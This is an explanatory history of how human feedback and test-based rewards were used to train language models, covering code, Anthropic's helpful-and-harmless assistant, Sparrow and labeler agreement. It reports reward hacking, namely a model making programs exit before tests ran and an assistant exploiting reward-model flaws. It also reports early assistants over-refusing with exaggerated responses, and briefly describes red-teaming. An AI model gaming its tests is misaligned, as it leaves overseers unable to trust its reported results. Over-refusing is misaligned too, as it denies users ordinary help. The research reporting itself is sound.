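OpenAI's instruction-following models got very little human feedback on code. Ouyang and colleagues reported that code was a tiny minority of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, and they generally told labelers to skip items that required expertise they lacked. InstructGPT could still answer questions about code. In one example, the prompt showed a function for calculating binomial coefficients (the bracketed numbers in the pass@k formula) and asked what its list C was for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer. InstructGPT explained that the list stores values of the coefficient as the function runs, which was not quite right but did address the question. GPT-3 answered the same question about half the time, which fits OpenAI's view that human feedback training unlocks abilities the base model already had.

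The next base model, code-davinci-002, was much better at code. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on this GPT-3.5 model. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) gives code-davinci-002 a score of 47.0% on HumanEval with one attempt, compared with 28.8% for the largest Codex model from 2021. The survey also shows that papers sometimes report different scores for the same model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

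Schulman told Patel that GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and that his team built its chat assistant on it. The team quickly noticed that the assistant was good at helping with code, which he remembered as one of the things that excited them. He contrasted it with Google's LaMDA, which he saw as a chatbot mainly for fun that could not help him refactor his code (reorganize it without changing what it does). Coding help also gives people a practical reason to continue a conversation, because a programmer can run the assistant's code and paste any error into the next message.

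### Did learning code improve reasoning?

Eleven days after ChatGPT's release, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an analysis of where its abilities had come from. They speculated that training on code was partly why OpenAI's 002 models reasoned better than the 001 models. This is plausible because a program breaks a problem into explicit steps, and a later step often depends on a value set much earlier. But the two generations also differed in other ways, so comparing them could not show whether training on code had improved reasoning.

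A proper test would be an ablation, in which researchers train otherwise identical models with and without code. When Patel asked Schulman about the claim in 2024, he said he wasn't aware of any public ablations and would be very interested in the results. He added that such experiments are hard because nobody can afford to train many large models.

*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code did better on most reasoning tasks than text-only models with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. Most of the tasks did not involve code. However, the text-only models came from an earlier project, so their training data may have differed in other ways too. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists several more studies that found improvements in models of various sizes and designs.

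Other experiments found both gains and losses. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) found that adding code raised a model's scores on the quarter of tasks where it did best, but made its scores vary more across tasks as a whole. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), they noted that other researchers' findings conflicted. Code seemed to help models keep track of the things described in a text, but one study found no benefit on tasks from cognitive psychology.

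*The Magic Correlations* (2026) describes tests of models whose training data was 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among the models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code did worse on two tests of reasoning about everyday physical situations, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. They tended to do better on tests of social and general common sense, but those correlations were only between 0.24 and 0.51. With nine mixtures of data, correlations that small could easily be due to chance, so the losses are better established than the gains.

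*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports the least favorable results. With code in the training data, a model scored about 2% lower on the same two physical reasoning tests and 14.38% lower on average in harder mathematics. Scores in easier school mathematics hardly changed. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the results reflect the loss of other data as well as the effects of code. They may not apply to a company that can add code without removing other data.

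The general claim is too strong. Code can improve reasoning, but the effect depends on the task and on what the code replaces. These experiments also don't show what happened in GPT-3.5. Schulman warned that a small model might fail to transfer skills between kinds of data even when a larger one would succeed, because small models have to rely more on memorization. Some of the reasoning people admired in ChatGPT may have come from its base model's training on code, in which case human feedback deserves less of the credit.

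### What tests leave out

The more important difference for training on human feedback is that a computer can run thousands of unit tests in the time a labeler needs to read one program. For most programs, the results are the same every time, and they do not depend on whether the code looks convincing. But a test covers only the behavior somebody thought to check. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that test-based evaluations depend heavily on the quality of the tests and cannot fully assess code quality. A program may pass every test and still be too confusing to change safely.

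Chen and colleagues also tried a task that automatic tests could not grade. They reversed HumanEval by training a model, Codex-D, to write a docstring for existing code. The researchers read 1,640 of these docstrings themselves and judged 20.3% correct. The others often left out an important detail, such as the number of decimal places an answer needed, or described something suggested by the function's name but unrelated to its code. Some imitated the habits of real programmers, including one that read "I just found this function online."

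Tests also can't determine what an unclear request means. If a customer asks for a list of recent orders, a test can check that the list is in date order, but it can't check that the list includes the right orders until someone decides what counts as recent. The HumanEval researchers made such decisions when they wrote the docstrings and tests. People using a chat assistant may not have decided yet, and only they can say whether the assistant guessed correctly.

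### Rewards from tests

Chen and colleagues had proposed tests as an aid for labelers, and developers have since also used tests in place of labelers. A verifiable reward is a training reward computed by an automated check, such as 1 if a program passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning then works as it did for InstructGPT, except that the check replaces the reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, partly in this way. Programs checked R1's answers to mathematics problems and ran test cases on its code. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek still used reward models trained on preferences, because there was no correct answer to check against.

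Supervised training can remain useful even when answers are easy to check. *CodeReasoner* (2025) trains models to work out what a program will output, or what input would produce a given output. Both kinds of answer can be checked by running the program. It uses instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and leaving out either stage made results significantly worse. In one case, the model trained only with instruction tuning identified that the missing input could be a string or a list but kept switching between the two, while the model trained with both stages solved the problem.

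Replacing the reward model with tests removes one source of error, but training can also exploit a weak test. One HumanEval docstring asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and gives two examples. If the reward depended only on those examples, a program that stored the two answers would earn the full reward but fail on any other list.

A model can write incorrect programs that pass weak tests even if it was never trained to exploit those tests. Chen and colleagues had Codex write 1,000 programs for each problem in APPS, a collection of coding exercises, kept those that passed the three examples in the problem's description, and checked them with the full set of tests. Codex wrote at least one correct program for 3.7% of the interview-level problems, but a program picked at random from those that passed the examples was correct for only 2.6%. The difference is due to incorrect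 programs that passed the examples. These were ordinary mistakes, since Codex had received no reward for passing. Reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the examples would make such programs more common, because it would reward them as much as correct ones.

This has since happened. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model in training had learned to make programs exit before all their tests had run, which the scoring software counted as success. Developers can fix a loophole once they find it, keep some tests hidden, or generate many more tests. Ziegler and colleagues mention earlier work in which automatically generated tests reduced the number of wrong programs that passed. But more tests do not help with readability or intent, which the tests do not measure.

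### Rewards from accepted suggestions

Code editors can get some of this missing information from their users. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) uses records of developers' behavior to filter suggestions in advance. Editors can also use this information to train the model itself. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, announced that it was training its suggestion model with reinforcement learning on what users accepted and rejected.

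A reward for this purpose has to discourage unwanted suggestions as well as encourage useful ones. Suppose a model gets 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, or $p - 0.25$. The model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. This kind of feedback doesn't require anyone to write a test or compare two responses, and users can consider style and purpose when they accept or reject a suggestion.

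Programmers may also accept code with a bug they haven't noticed, and the reward can improve without any benefit to them. The GitHub researchers gave the example of cutting a suggestion in half and showing the parts one after the other. Under the reward above, a suggestion with a 50% chance of acceptance earns 0.25 points on average. If users who accept the first half always accept the second, the two halves together earn 0.625, although the programmer ends up with the same code. The researchers therefore advised against using the acceptance rate as the only measure of quality. They considered it more suitable for comparing small changes to a model when the display of suggestions stays the same.

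## How was human feedback collected inside conversations?

Like programmers using Copilot, people who talk with a chatbot and judge its replies know what they wanted from it. Between 2020 and 2022, Google, Meta, Anthropic and DeepMind collected judgements of replies in conversations, but they asked people to judge different things, which affected what their models learned.

### Chatbots built for conversation

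In January 2020, Google introduced Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on public conversations from social media. Because this text was dialogue, Meena continued a message with a reply. People answered yes or no to whether each reply made sense in the conversation and whether it was specific to that conversation. Google needed to ask about specificity because "I don't know" makes sense after almost any message. Averaged over the two questions, the best version of Meena scored 79%, while replies written by people scored 86%. Google used these ratings to evaluate Meena but not to train it.

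Google did train on ratings for LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter model it described in January 2022. (FLAN started from the same base model.) Labelers rated LaMDA's replies for sense, specificity, interest and safety, and Google fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings as well as to write replies. For each message, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, discarded any with a low predicted safety rating, ranked the rest by predicted quality, and showed the user only the top one. Sense counted three times as much in the ranking as specificity or interest. This is best-of-n sampling with a safety filter, except that the same model wrote and scored the replies.

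LaMDA's training was entirely supervised. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also pointed out that LaMDA's labelers gave absolute ratings, judging each reply by itself. Such ratings don't train the model to prefer the better of two replies if both are sensible, specific and interesting.

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, partly to collect feedback from ordinary users. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes this feedback as a good-or-bad mark for each reply and suggestions for a better one. A suggestion is more useful than a bad mark because the model can learn to imitate it. But Meta could not trust everything users sent, since some tried to provoke offensive replies. In 2023 it trained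 an updated version called BlenderBot 3x on the public conversations, using methods meant to learn from helpful users and ignore hostile ones. People preferred talking with the new version, and it gave safer replies.

Schulman thought such chatbots were mainly for fun because the model in Google's published examples, he told Patel, mostly pretended to be some character. A few selected examples cannot show how useful LaMDA would have been at practical tasks, but his impression fits the ratings LaMDA was trained on. A labeler could rate a reply as sensible, specific and interesting even if it did little to help with the user's request.

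### An assistant made from a prompt

Anthropic wanted a general assistant rather than an entertaining chatbot. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues there made one from a base model without any human feedback. They wrote 14 sample conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and placed them before the user's message. The conversations served as a few-shot prompt that demonstrated a character instead of a task.

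The prompt was about 4,600 words long, and the model had to process all of it before every reply. To avoid this, Anthropic used context distillation, which trains a model to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as with it. Bai and colleagues reported that the distilled model performed about as well as the prompted one. They started training on human feedback from a distilled model with 52 billion parameters.

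### A choice at every turn

Bai and colleagues chose conversation as the task because people are familiar with it and almost any text-based work can be done through it. Labelers could ask for help with anything that needed only text. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from that reply.

Suppose a labeler asks for an email that offers a job candidate a more senior role than the one she applied for. The screen shows drafts A and B. The labeler chooses A, and B disappears. The labeler then asks for a joke at the end, gets versions C and D, and chooses D. This short conversation yields two comparisons:

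| Prompt | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the email | Draft A | Draft B |
| Request for the email, draft A, request for a joke | Version D | Version C |

The second prompt includes the earlier exchange, so a reward model trained on this data learns to score a reply in its context. If version C had a good joke but left out the job offer, the labeler would probably reject it, and the reward model could learn from this that an edited email should keep its original purpose. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. Anthropic trained its reward models, which it called preference models, to predict the labelers' choices, much as OpenAI had.

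The conversations also provided prompts for reinforcement learning. The assistant received a conversation up to one of its own turns and wrote a new reply, which the reward model scored. As with InstructGPT, each score was for a single reply, even when the prompt contained a long conversation. In the main experiments, 137,000 prompts came from labelers' conversations. A language model wrote the other 369,000, about 73% of the total, after seeing about ten good human requests. The researchers found that the assistant learned about equally well from both kinds.

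Anthropic's labelers, unlike InstructGPT's, wrote the requests themselves and could correct a misunderstanding in their next message. But they were paid to think of something to ask. OpenAI's customers typed their prompts for their own purposes, so those prompts were probably a better sample of what people wanted from a model.

Most of the labelers were Americans working through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and others came from Upwork. Early in the project, the researchers found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. They decided which of these workers to keep by reading their conversations for variety and sophistication, because they suspected that people who wrote well would also judge well, and because a conversation is quicker to assess than a long list of choices. They did not screen labelers on their choices, which later turned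 out to match the researchers' own rather poorly.

The researchers mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" meant. They told labelers that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect much fact-checking, and labelers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. Labelers also indicated how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. The researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so each comparison in the training data again contained one bit of information.

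The reward model predicted labelers' choices slightly better for the first reply in a conversation than for later ones. Its accuracy was nearly constant across the later replies.

### Separate collections for help and harm

Anthropic's labelers asked the model for help in some conversations and tried to make it misbehave in others, a practice called red-teaming. They might ask for help planning a bank robbery or try to provoke abusive language. In these red-teaming conversations, they chose the more harmful of the two replies, and the training treated the other one as better. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, confirms that the company collected the two sets of data separately.

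The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets conflicted. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on only one of them, it did much worse than random guessing on the other. One would expect this if, for example, labelers usually prefer a detailed answer when they want help and usually reject it when they ask for something dangerous. A reward model trained on both datasets could learn to tell the two situations apart, and larger models did this better. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

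Training an assistant to be both helpful and harmless was harder. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" scores high on harmlessness, and a model only has to recognize a harmful request to use it well, whereas being helpful requires a different reply each time.

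The way labelers chose replies made this worse. Because each conversation continued from the chosen reply, conversations about ordinary tasks tended to improve from turn to turn, while red-teaming conversations deteriorated. Suppose the model first offers the bank robber two replies, a refusal and a useful tip. The labeler chooses the tip, so the next two replies come after the assistant has already started helping with the robbery. The resulting data records which of two replies is worse but contains few examples of a really good one. The researchers wanted an assistant that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation", but beyond the first turn their data gave the assistant almost no chance to learn this.

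Anthropic had asked labelers to choose the more harmful reply because it wanted to explore how badly the model could behave. It had also tried asking them to provoke harm but choose the less harmful reply, which confused some labelers and led to mistakes. For the current assistant, Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. It advised others to have labelers mostly choose the better reply and planned to do so itself, with clearer instructions. For the method in *Constitutional AI*, it instead collected human comparisons only for helpfulness and used feedback from an AI model for harmlessness.

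### Retraining on fresh conversations

To find out when an assistant starts to exploit its reward model's flaws, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to score well on one reward model and evaluated its replies with the other. The two scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the assistant had begun to exploit that model's flaws. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

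Anthropic's penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.02 for OpenAI's. The Anthropic researchers thought even this small penalty might be unnecessary. A smaller penalty lets the assistant change more, so the reward model has to be accurate for a wider range of replies.

Their solution was to regularly collect new comparisons and retrain, which OpenAI had done only to a limited extent for InstructGPT. About once a week for around five weeks, they combined the old data with labelers' choices between the latest replies, trained a new reward model and a new assistant, and had labelers talk with the new assistant. They called this "iterated online" training, although the assistant did not learn during a conversation.

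The researchers worried that the new data would lack variety, because reinforcement learning makes a model's replies more alike. They therefore let labelers talk with several versions of the assistant at once. This also let them compare the versions directly and see whether the assistant was improving.

The full dataset came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
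|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, before any human feedback | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Distilled model with best-of-n sampling, usually best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants trained with reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Labelers clearly preferred the assistants trained with the fresh data to earlier ones, but the newer assistants had also trained on about 20% more comparisons and with improved settings. To isolate the effect of the fresh data, the researchers ran a controlled experiment on helpfulness alone. One assistant trained on the 44,000 comparisons from the distilled model, and the other trained on the same number, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. All other settings were the same, and labelers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

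This is good evidence that comparisons between better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons between worse ones. It is weaker evidence for weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs a reward model but no repeated training of the assistant. The researchers also acknowledged that the labelers may have become better at the task during the project, which would have made the later comparisons more useful even without a better assistant.

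Newer comparisons were also harder to predict. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of labelers' choices between replies from the distilled model, 70% with best-of-n sampling, and 67% for the retrained assistants. The researchers took this as a sign that the replies had improved, since it is harder to choose between two good replies. But it also means the model may learn less and less from the same amount of labeling.

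### How good was Anthropic's assistant?

Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant. They removed the last reply from each conversation and had their assistants write a replacement. To avoid showing only the best output, they generated 17 replies and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Labelers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's replies to the writers' 56% of the time (57% in the paper's introduction). They preferred the replies of an assistant trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

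The researchers warned against reading much into this. Many of the writers' questions were "softballs", such as a request to explain everything about fracking, and the conversations often didn't resemble anything people would need practical help with. The researchers expected that a sophisticated human assistant would still be considerably more useful over chat.

On academic tests, the training generally improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when the prompt contained no examples, with TriviaQA the main exception, but it made smaller models worse. InstructGPT's scores had fallen on several tests even though OpenAI mixed ordinary text into its training, which Anthropic didn't do. The two projects used different base models and mostly different tests, so these results don't show that feedback from conversations preserves a model's abilities better.

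The same training also improved programming, even though the conversations contained hardly any code. When the researchers applied it to models with extra training on Python code, the larger models solved more HumanEval problems, presumably because they had become better at following instructions in general. But the improvement was modest, and adding a few coding examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. The training also didn't help when the prompt contained buggy code, which is where Codex had continued its users' mistakes.

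### Sparrow: preferences and rules

DeepMind introduced Sparrow in September 2022 as an assistant for answering questions and follow-up questions. It started from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model, with a handwritten prompt that showed an assistant talking with a user. The prompt included cases where the assistant declined to answer. In one, the user asked about a tingling leg, and the assistant said that it was not a doctor and recommended seeing one.

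Glaese and colleagues collected preferences much as Anthropic had, with labelers choosing a reply and continuing the conversation from it. But instead of writing the user's messages, labelers chose the best of several suggested by a model with a different prompt. This made conversations easier to produce, but labelers were again judging answers to questions they had not written.

For the other kind of feedback, the researchers wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening." Each labeler saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in a conversation, and then reported whether it had. Anthropic's labelers had used their own ideas of harm, but DeepMind could use the rules to direct labelers to problems on which it had little data. When the researchers had labelers look for harm in general, few asked for financial advice, even though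 the instructions listed it.

The table below compares these methods with LaMDA's.

| | LaMDA | Anthropic's assistant | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's messages | People talking with the chatbot | The labeler | A model when collecting preferences; the labeler when testing a rule |
| Who judges | Labelers, in a separate step | The person having the conversation | The person choosing the messages or testing the rule |
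| What they judge | Sense, specificity, interest and safety of a reply | Which of two replies is more helpful, or more harmful | Which message is best; whether the conversation broke the rule |
| When the model changes | After the ratings are complete | About weekly in the final phase | Repeatedly, as new feedback comes in |

DeepMind trained separate reward models for preferences and rules. The preference model scored a reply, as in the other projects. The rule model took a conversation and a rule as input and predicted whether Sparrow had broken that rule at any point. DeepMind trained just one rule model, so that it could learn from all the rules together, although Schulman said on TalkRL that Sparrow used many rule-specific reward models.

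Splitting harm into rules made the feedback more useful for training. In one experiment, DeepMind trained the rule model and an ordinary harm detector on the same conversations. It then measured how often each one gave a higher risk score to a conversation that broke a rule than to one that didn't, with 0.5 being chance. The rule model scored 0.85 and the harm detector 0.77. With half the training data, the rule model scored 0.81, still better than the harm detector with all of it. Red-teaming can be upsetting work, so a method that needs less data exposes fewer people to it.

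But when labelers looked for harm in general, at least 19 of their conversations revealed problems that none of the rules covered.

### Choosing Sparrow's replies

Before each reply, Sparrow generated eight candidates. It wrote four directly. For the others, it wrote two Google searches, took two results from each, and based one candidate on each result. It then chose the candidate with the highest value of

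$$R_{\mathrm{rerank}} = \frac{e^{R_{pr}}}{e^{R_{pr}} + e^{\mathrm{AVG}(R_{pr})}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $R_{pr}$ is the preference model's score for the candidate, and $\mathrm{AVG}(R_{pr})$ is the model's average score over a set of test data. The first part of the formula works like the logistic function in InstructGPT's loss and gives the estimated chance that a labeler would prefer this candidate to an average one. $R_{\mathrm{rule}_i}$ is the estimated chance that the candidate follows rule $i$, and $n$ is the number of rules. The second part is the geometric mean of these $n$ chances.

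This formula can favor a reply that almost certainly breaks a rule if its preference score is high enough. Suppose a candidate's preference score is one point above average, so the first part is 0.73. The candidate is certain to follow 22 of the 23 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last. The geometric mean is $0.01^{1/23}$, or 0.82, and the total is 0.60. A candidate with an average preference score that is certain to follow every rule gets only 0.50, so Sparrow would choose the first candidate.

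Reinforcement learning used the same reward models, adding the average score across all the rules to the preference score. Anthropic's assistant was trained on conversations people had already had or on requests from a model. Sparrow could also continue its own conversations, playing both the user and the assistant for up to 12 messages, and each message received its own reward. Its training included questions from ELI5, parts of conversations with labelers, and hostile questions from another language model.

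### Evidence and rule-breaking

When Sparrow used a search result, labelers saw the relevant passage next to the reply. As with GopherCite, they judged whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it. The table shows the results for questions that labelers thought needed evidence.

| Version | Gave evidence | Reply plausible and supported, when it gave evidence |
|---|---|---|
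| Prompt only, one reply | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt only, best of 8 | 88% | 71% |
| Supervised training, best of 8 | 91% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 8 (Sparrow) | 84% | 78% |

Sparrow had the highest rate of supported replies, but its lead over the supervised version was within the margin of error. If a missing source counts as a failure, Sparrow gave a supported reply to about 66% of these questions and the supervised version to about 69%. This count slightly understates Sparrow's performance because labelers decided, after reading its replies without evidence, that about half of them needed none. Still, reinforcement learning does not seem to have made Sparrow much better at supporting its replies.

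Some of the researchers also checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They judged around 80% of Sparrow's replies true or mostly true, but added that errors were easy to find if one looked for them.

When labelers tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow followed most rules much better than the prompted model did in these conversations, but it didn't improve on the rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights against groups, medical advice and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these rules to protect labelers from distressing work. Sparrow also often found web pages that seemed to support medical advice or a stereotype.

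The researchers suspected that the way they had divided the work was another cause. Many of the people who chose the best reply had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke them. When DeepMind trained a version on preferences alone, people liked its replies much more than the prompted model's, but it also broke more rules. Anthropic had found the same conflict between pleasing people and avoiding harm.

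Judging individual replies or conversations can also miss harm that only appears across many of them. An assistant could follow the rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention women when asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues tested for such bias with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, where the right answer was "I don't know". On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (always giving the stereotypical answer), the score rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, largely because the trained model gave the "I don't know" answer less often.

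## Is a chat easier to judge than a text completion?

Anthropic's and DeepMind's labelers chose between replies in a conversation, while InstructGPT's labelers compared texts a model had written in response to a prompt. John Schulman came to believe that this difference mattered a good deal, and said so to Patel in 2024 while explaining why OpenAI's chat models were easier to use than its instruct models.

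### Schulman's argument

Schulman described the task of OpenAI's instruct models as completing a text in a helpful way. He thought this description confused both the labelers who had to pick the better completion and the model that had to learn from their choices. In a chat, people already have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so labelers can more easily tell what the model is supposed to do. In his view, this gave the chat model a more coherent personality and made it easier to get sensible behavior reliably. His argument also implies, though he didn't say so, that labelers should agree more often when they share an idea of good behavior.

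Suppose someone types "My landlord hasn't fixed the heating for three weeks" and a model produces two responses. Response A is "and last night I slept in my coat." Response B suggests writing to the landlord and keeping a copy of the letter. In a plain text box, a labeler could read the words as the start of a story and choose A, or as a plea for help and choose B. In a chat, the same words are a message from a person to an assistant, so nearly everyone would choose B.

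The chat format makes it clear who is speaking to whom, but not what the person wants. If response A were a draft letter to the landlord, then in either interface labelers could reasonably disagree about whether it was better than B. Some prompts are also clearer in a text box. One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper, "Johnathan Silver goes to the market every day, and brings back a", looks like a sentence to finish in a text box but like an accidental message in a chat.

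The argument also applies to the model. Schulman told TalkRL in 2022 that a question alone doesn't show a base model that the person wants a good answer rather than a joke or a riddle. He thought the model must do something like infer who wrote the prompt and continue in that style. A transcript with marked speakers provides much of this information. He also told Patel that an assistant fine-tuned only on English usually behaves well in Spanish, and suggested that the model had learned a helpful persona that carries over between languages.

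In April 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that human feedback should be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. They had chosen conversation partly because it is familiar, but they did not compare it with other formats.

### How disagreement weakens the reward

The loss used to train InstructGPT's reward model shows what happens when labelers disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of labelers prefers response A to response B, and let $\Delta$ be A's score minus B's. The average loss for this pair is

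$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. Solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 90% of labelers prefer response A to response B, the fitted score gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 60% do, it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If they split evenly, the two responses get the same score, so the reward used in reinforcement learning favors neither.

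During reinforcement learning, a higher score has to outweigh the KL penalty. For InstructGPT, making every token in a response twice as likely added a penalty of about 0.014 points per token. The table shows the longest response for which each score gap would offset this penalty.

| Labelers who prefer A | Fitted reward gap | Longest response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 158 tokens |
| 75% | 1.10 | 79 tokens |
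| 60% | 0.41 | 29 tokens |
| 50% | 0 | None |

A gap of 0.41 can have very different causes. Every labeler might find A slightly better and choose it 60% of the time. Or 60% of labelers might read the message about the heating as a plea for help and 40% as the start of a story, each confident in their choice. The reward model fits the same gap either way, although a mild preference for advice suits neither group. Most comparisons had only one labeler, so OpenAI usually couldn't tell these cases apart.

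Collecting more labels helps identify the majority preference, but a nearly even split requires many more of them. The number needed for a given confidence is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)/(p-0.5)^2$, where $p$ is the share who prefer A. This is 0.56 when 90% prefer A and 24 when 60% do, so the closer split takes about 43 times as many labels.

### Guessing what strangers wanted

InstructGPT's labelers faced the kind of difficulty Schulman described. They had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and they skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a labeler's guess might differ from what the customer intended. Labelers also couldn't see where the customer would use the text.

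Earlier in the project, labelers marked whether each response was "potentially harmful". Answering this took too much speculation about how people would use the response, so OpenAI replaced the question with ones about more specific problems, including whether the response would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI told labelers to consider, in borderline cases, which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

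This is some of the best support in the paper for Schulman's argument. When labelers found a general question too hard, OpenAI gave them a familiar role to imagine. But their screen showed a prompt next to a response and a set of rating buttons, not a chat interface, so people can evidently use the idea of a helpful assistant without having a conversation.

OpenAI's instructions also defined the task better than Schulman's later description suggests. They presented each prompt as a task from a user and explained how to read prompts that weren't phrased as requests. For example, if the prompt was "There once was a wise frog named Julius," labelers could assume that the user wanted the rest of the story. Other rules covered problems that also arise in chat, such as when a response can invent details. A reply to an email shouldn't claim without any basis that its sender is free next weekend,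 but an email to Socrates can make up whatever context it needs.

Most prompts seemed clear enough to the labelers. They marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts and 5.1% of the demonstration prompts as ambiguous, and they found the user's intent unclear in 7.9% of test prompts. One sample prompt, "start with where", would be just as obscure in a chat, but an assistant could ask what it meant.

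InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they agreed only half the time on the ambiguous 7.9% of prompts, as they would by chance, they must have agreed about 74.5% of the time on the rest. By this rough estimate, making the ambiguous prompts as clear as the others would have raised overall agreement by only about two percentage points. The effect could be larger if labelers misread many prompts that seemed clear to them.

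The labelers reported little confusion. All 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, and 11 strongly agreed. But only about half the team answered, and people may hesitate to criticize their employer. The survey question was also about the instructions, which could be clear even when a prompt was not.

### Did people agree more about chat?

If text completions were much harder to judge, InstructGPT's labelers should have agreed with each other less often than people who had the clear task of comparing summaries. The table shows the agreement rates that OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

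| What people compared | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to InstructGPT prompts | Labelers who produced training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| Responses to InstructGPT prompts | New labelers, with one another | 77.3% |
| Summaries | OpenAI researchers, with one another | 73% |
| Replies in Anthropic's chats | Anthropic researchers, with labelers | About 63% |

InstructGPT's labelers agreed about as often as researchers comparing summaries, a rate Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high given the complexity of the task. Agreement was lowest for chat, and Bai and colleagues called it poor. These results don't support the idea that people agree more about chat.

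The agreement rates are also weak evidence against the idea that chats are easier to judge, because the projects differed in too many ways. OpenAI gave detailed instructions and screened most of its labelers for agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic left more to its labelers' judgement. However, OpenAI's new labelers were not screened, and they agreed with each other even more often. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which may have been unusually hard, since its reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

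The Anthropic figure also measures agreement between people with different information. The labeler had written the messages and knew their purpose, while a researcher who read the conversation later had to guess it, much as InstructGPT's labelers did. The low agreement could mean that chats are hard for outsiders to judge, even if they are easy for the person chatting.

Agreement also depends on how similar the responses are. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two examples from OpenAI's summarization data. For one pair of summaries, 11 people chose each version, while for another pair everyone chose the same one, even though the task was equally clear both times. Anthropic's labelers sometimes compared two replies from the same model, which may have differed very little. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*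 gives an example of two replies from different test versions of ChatGPT that have nearly the same content.

An average agreement rate does not show these differences. Two people choosing independently would agree 72.6% of the time if opinion on every comparison split 84 to 16, or if everyone made the same choice on 45% of comparisons and chose at random on the rest. Better instructions might help greatly if the random choices came from unclear prompts, but they would help much less if people had slightly different tastes.

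### People can agree and still be wrong

Disagreement among labelers may not be the main problem, since Schulman said he worried more about consistent biases. He told TalkRL in 2022 that noise has to stay below some threshold for a model to learn anything, but that a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one. If he was right, a chat interface would help most by preventing mistakes that many labelers share, which agreement rates cannot reveal.

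For example, every labeler might read the message about the heating as a request for help when its author wanted the rest of a story. The labelers would then all agree on the wrong label. A chat interface could make this mistake more common because it encourages labelers to assume that the author is writing to an assistant.

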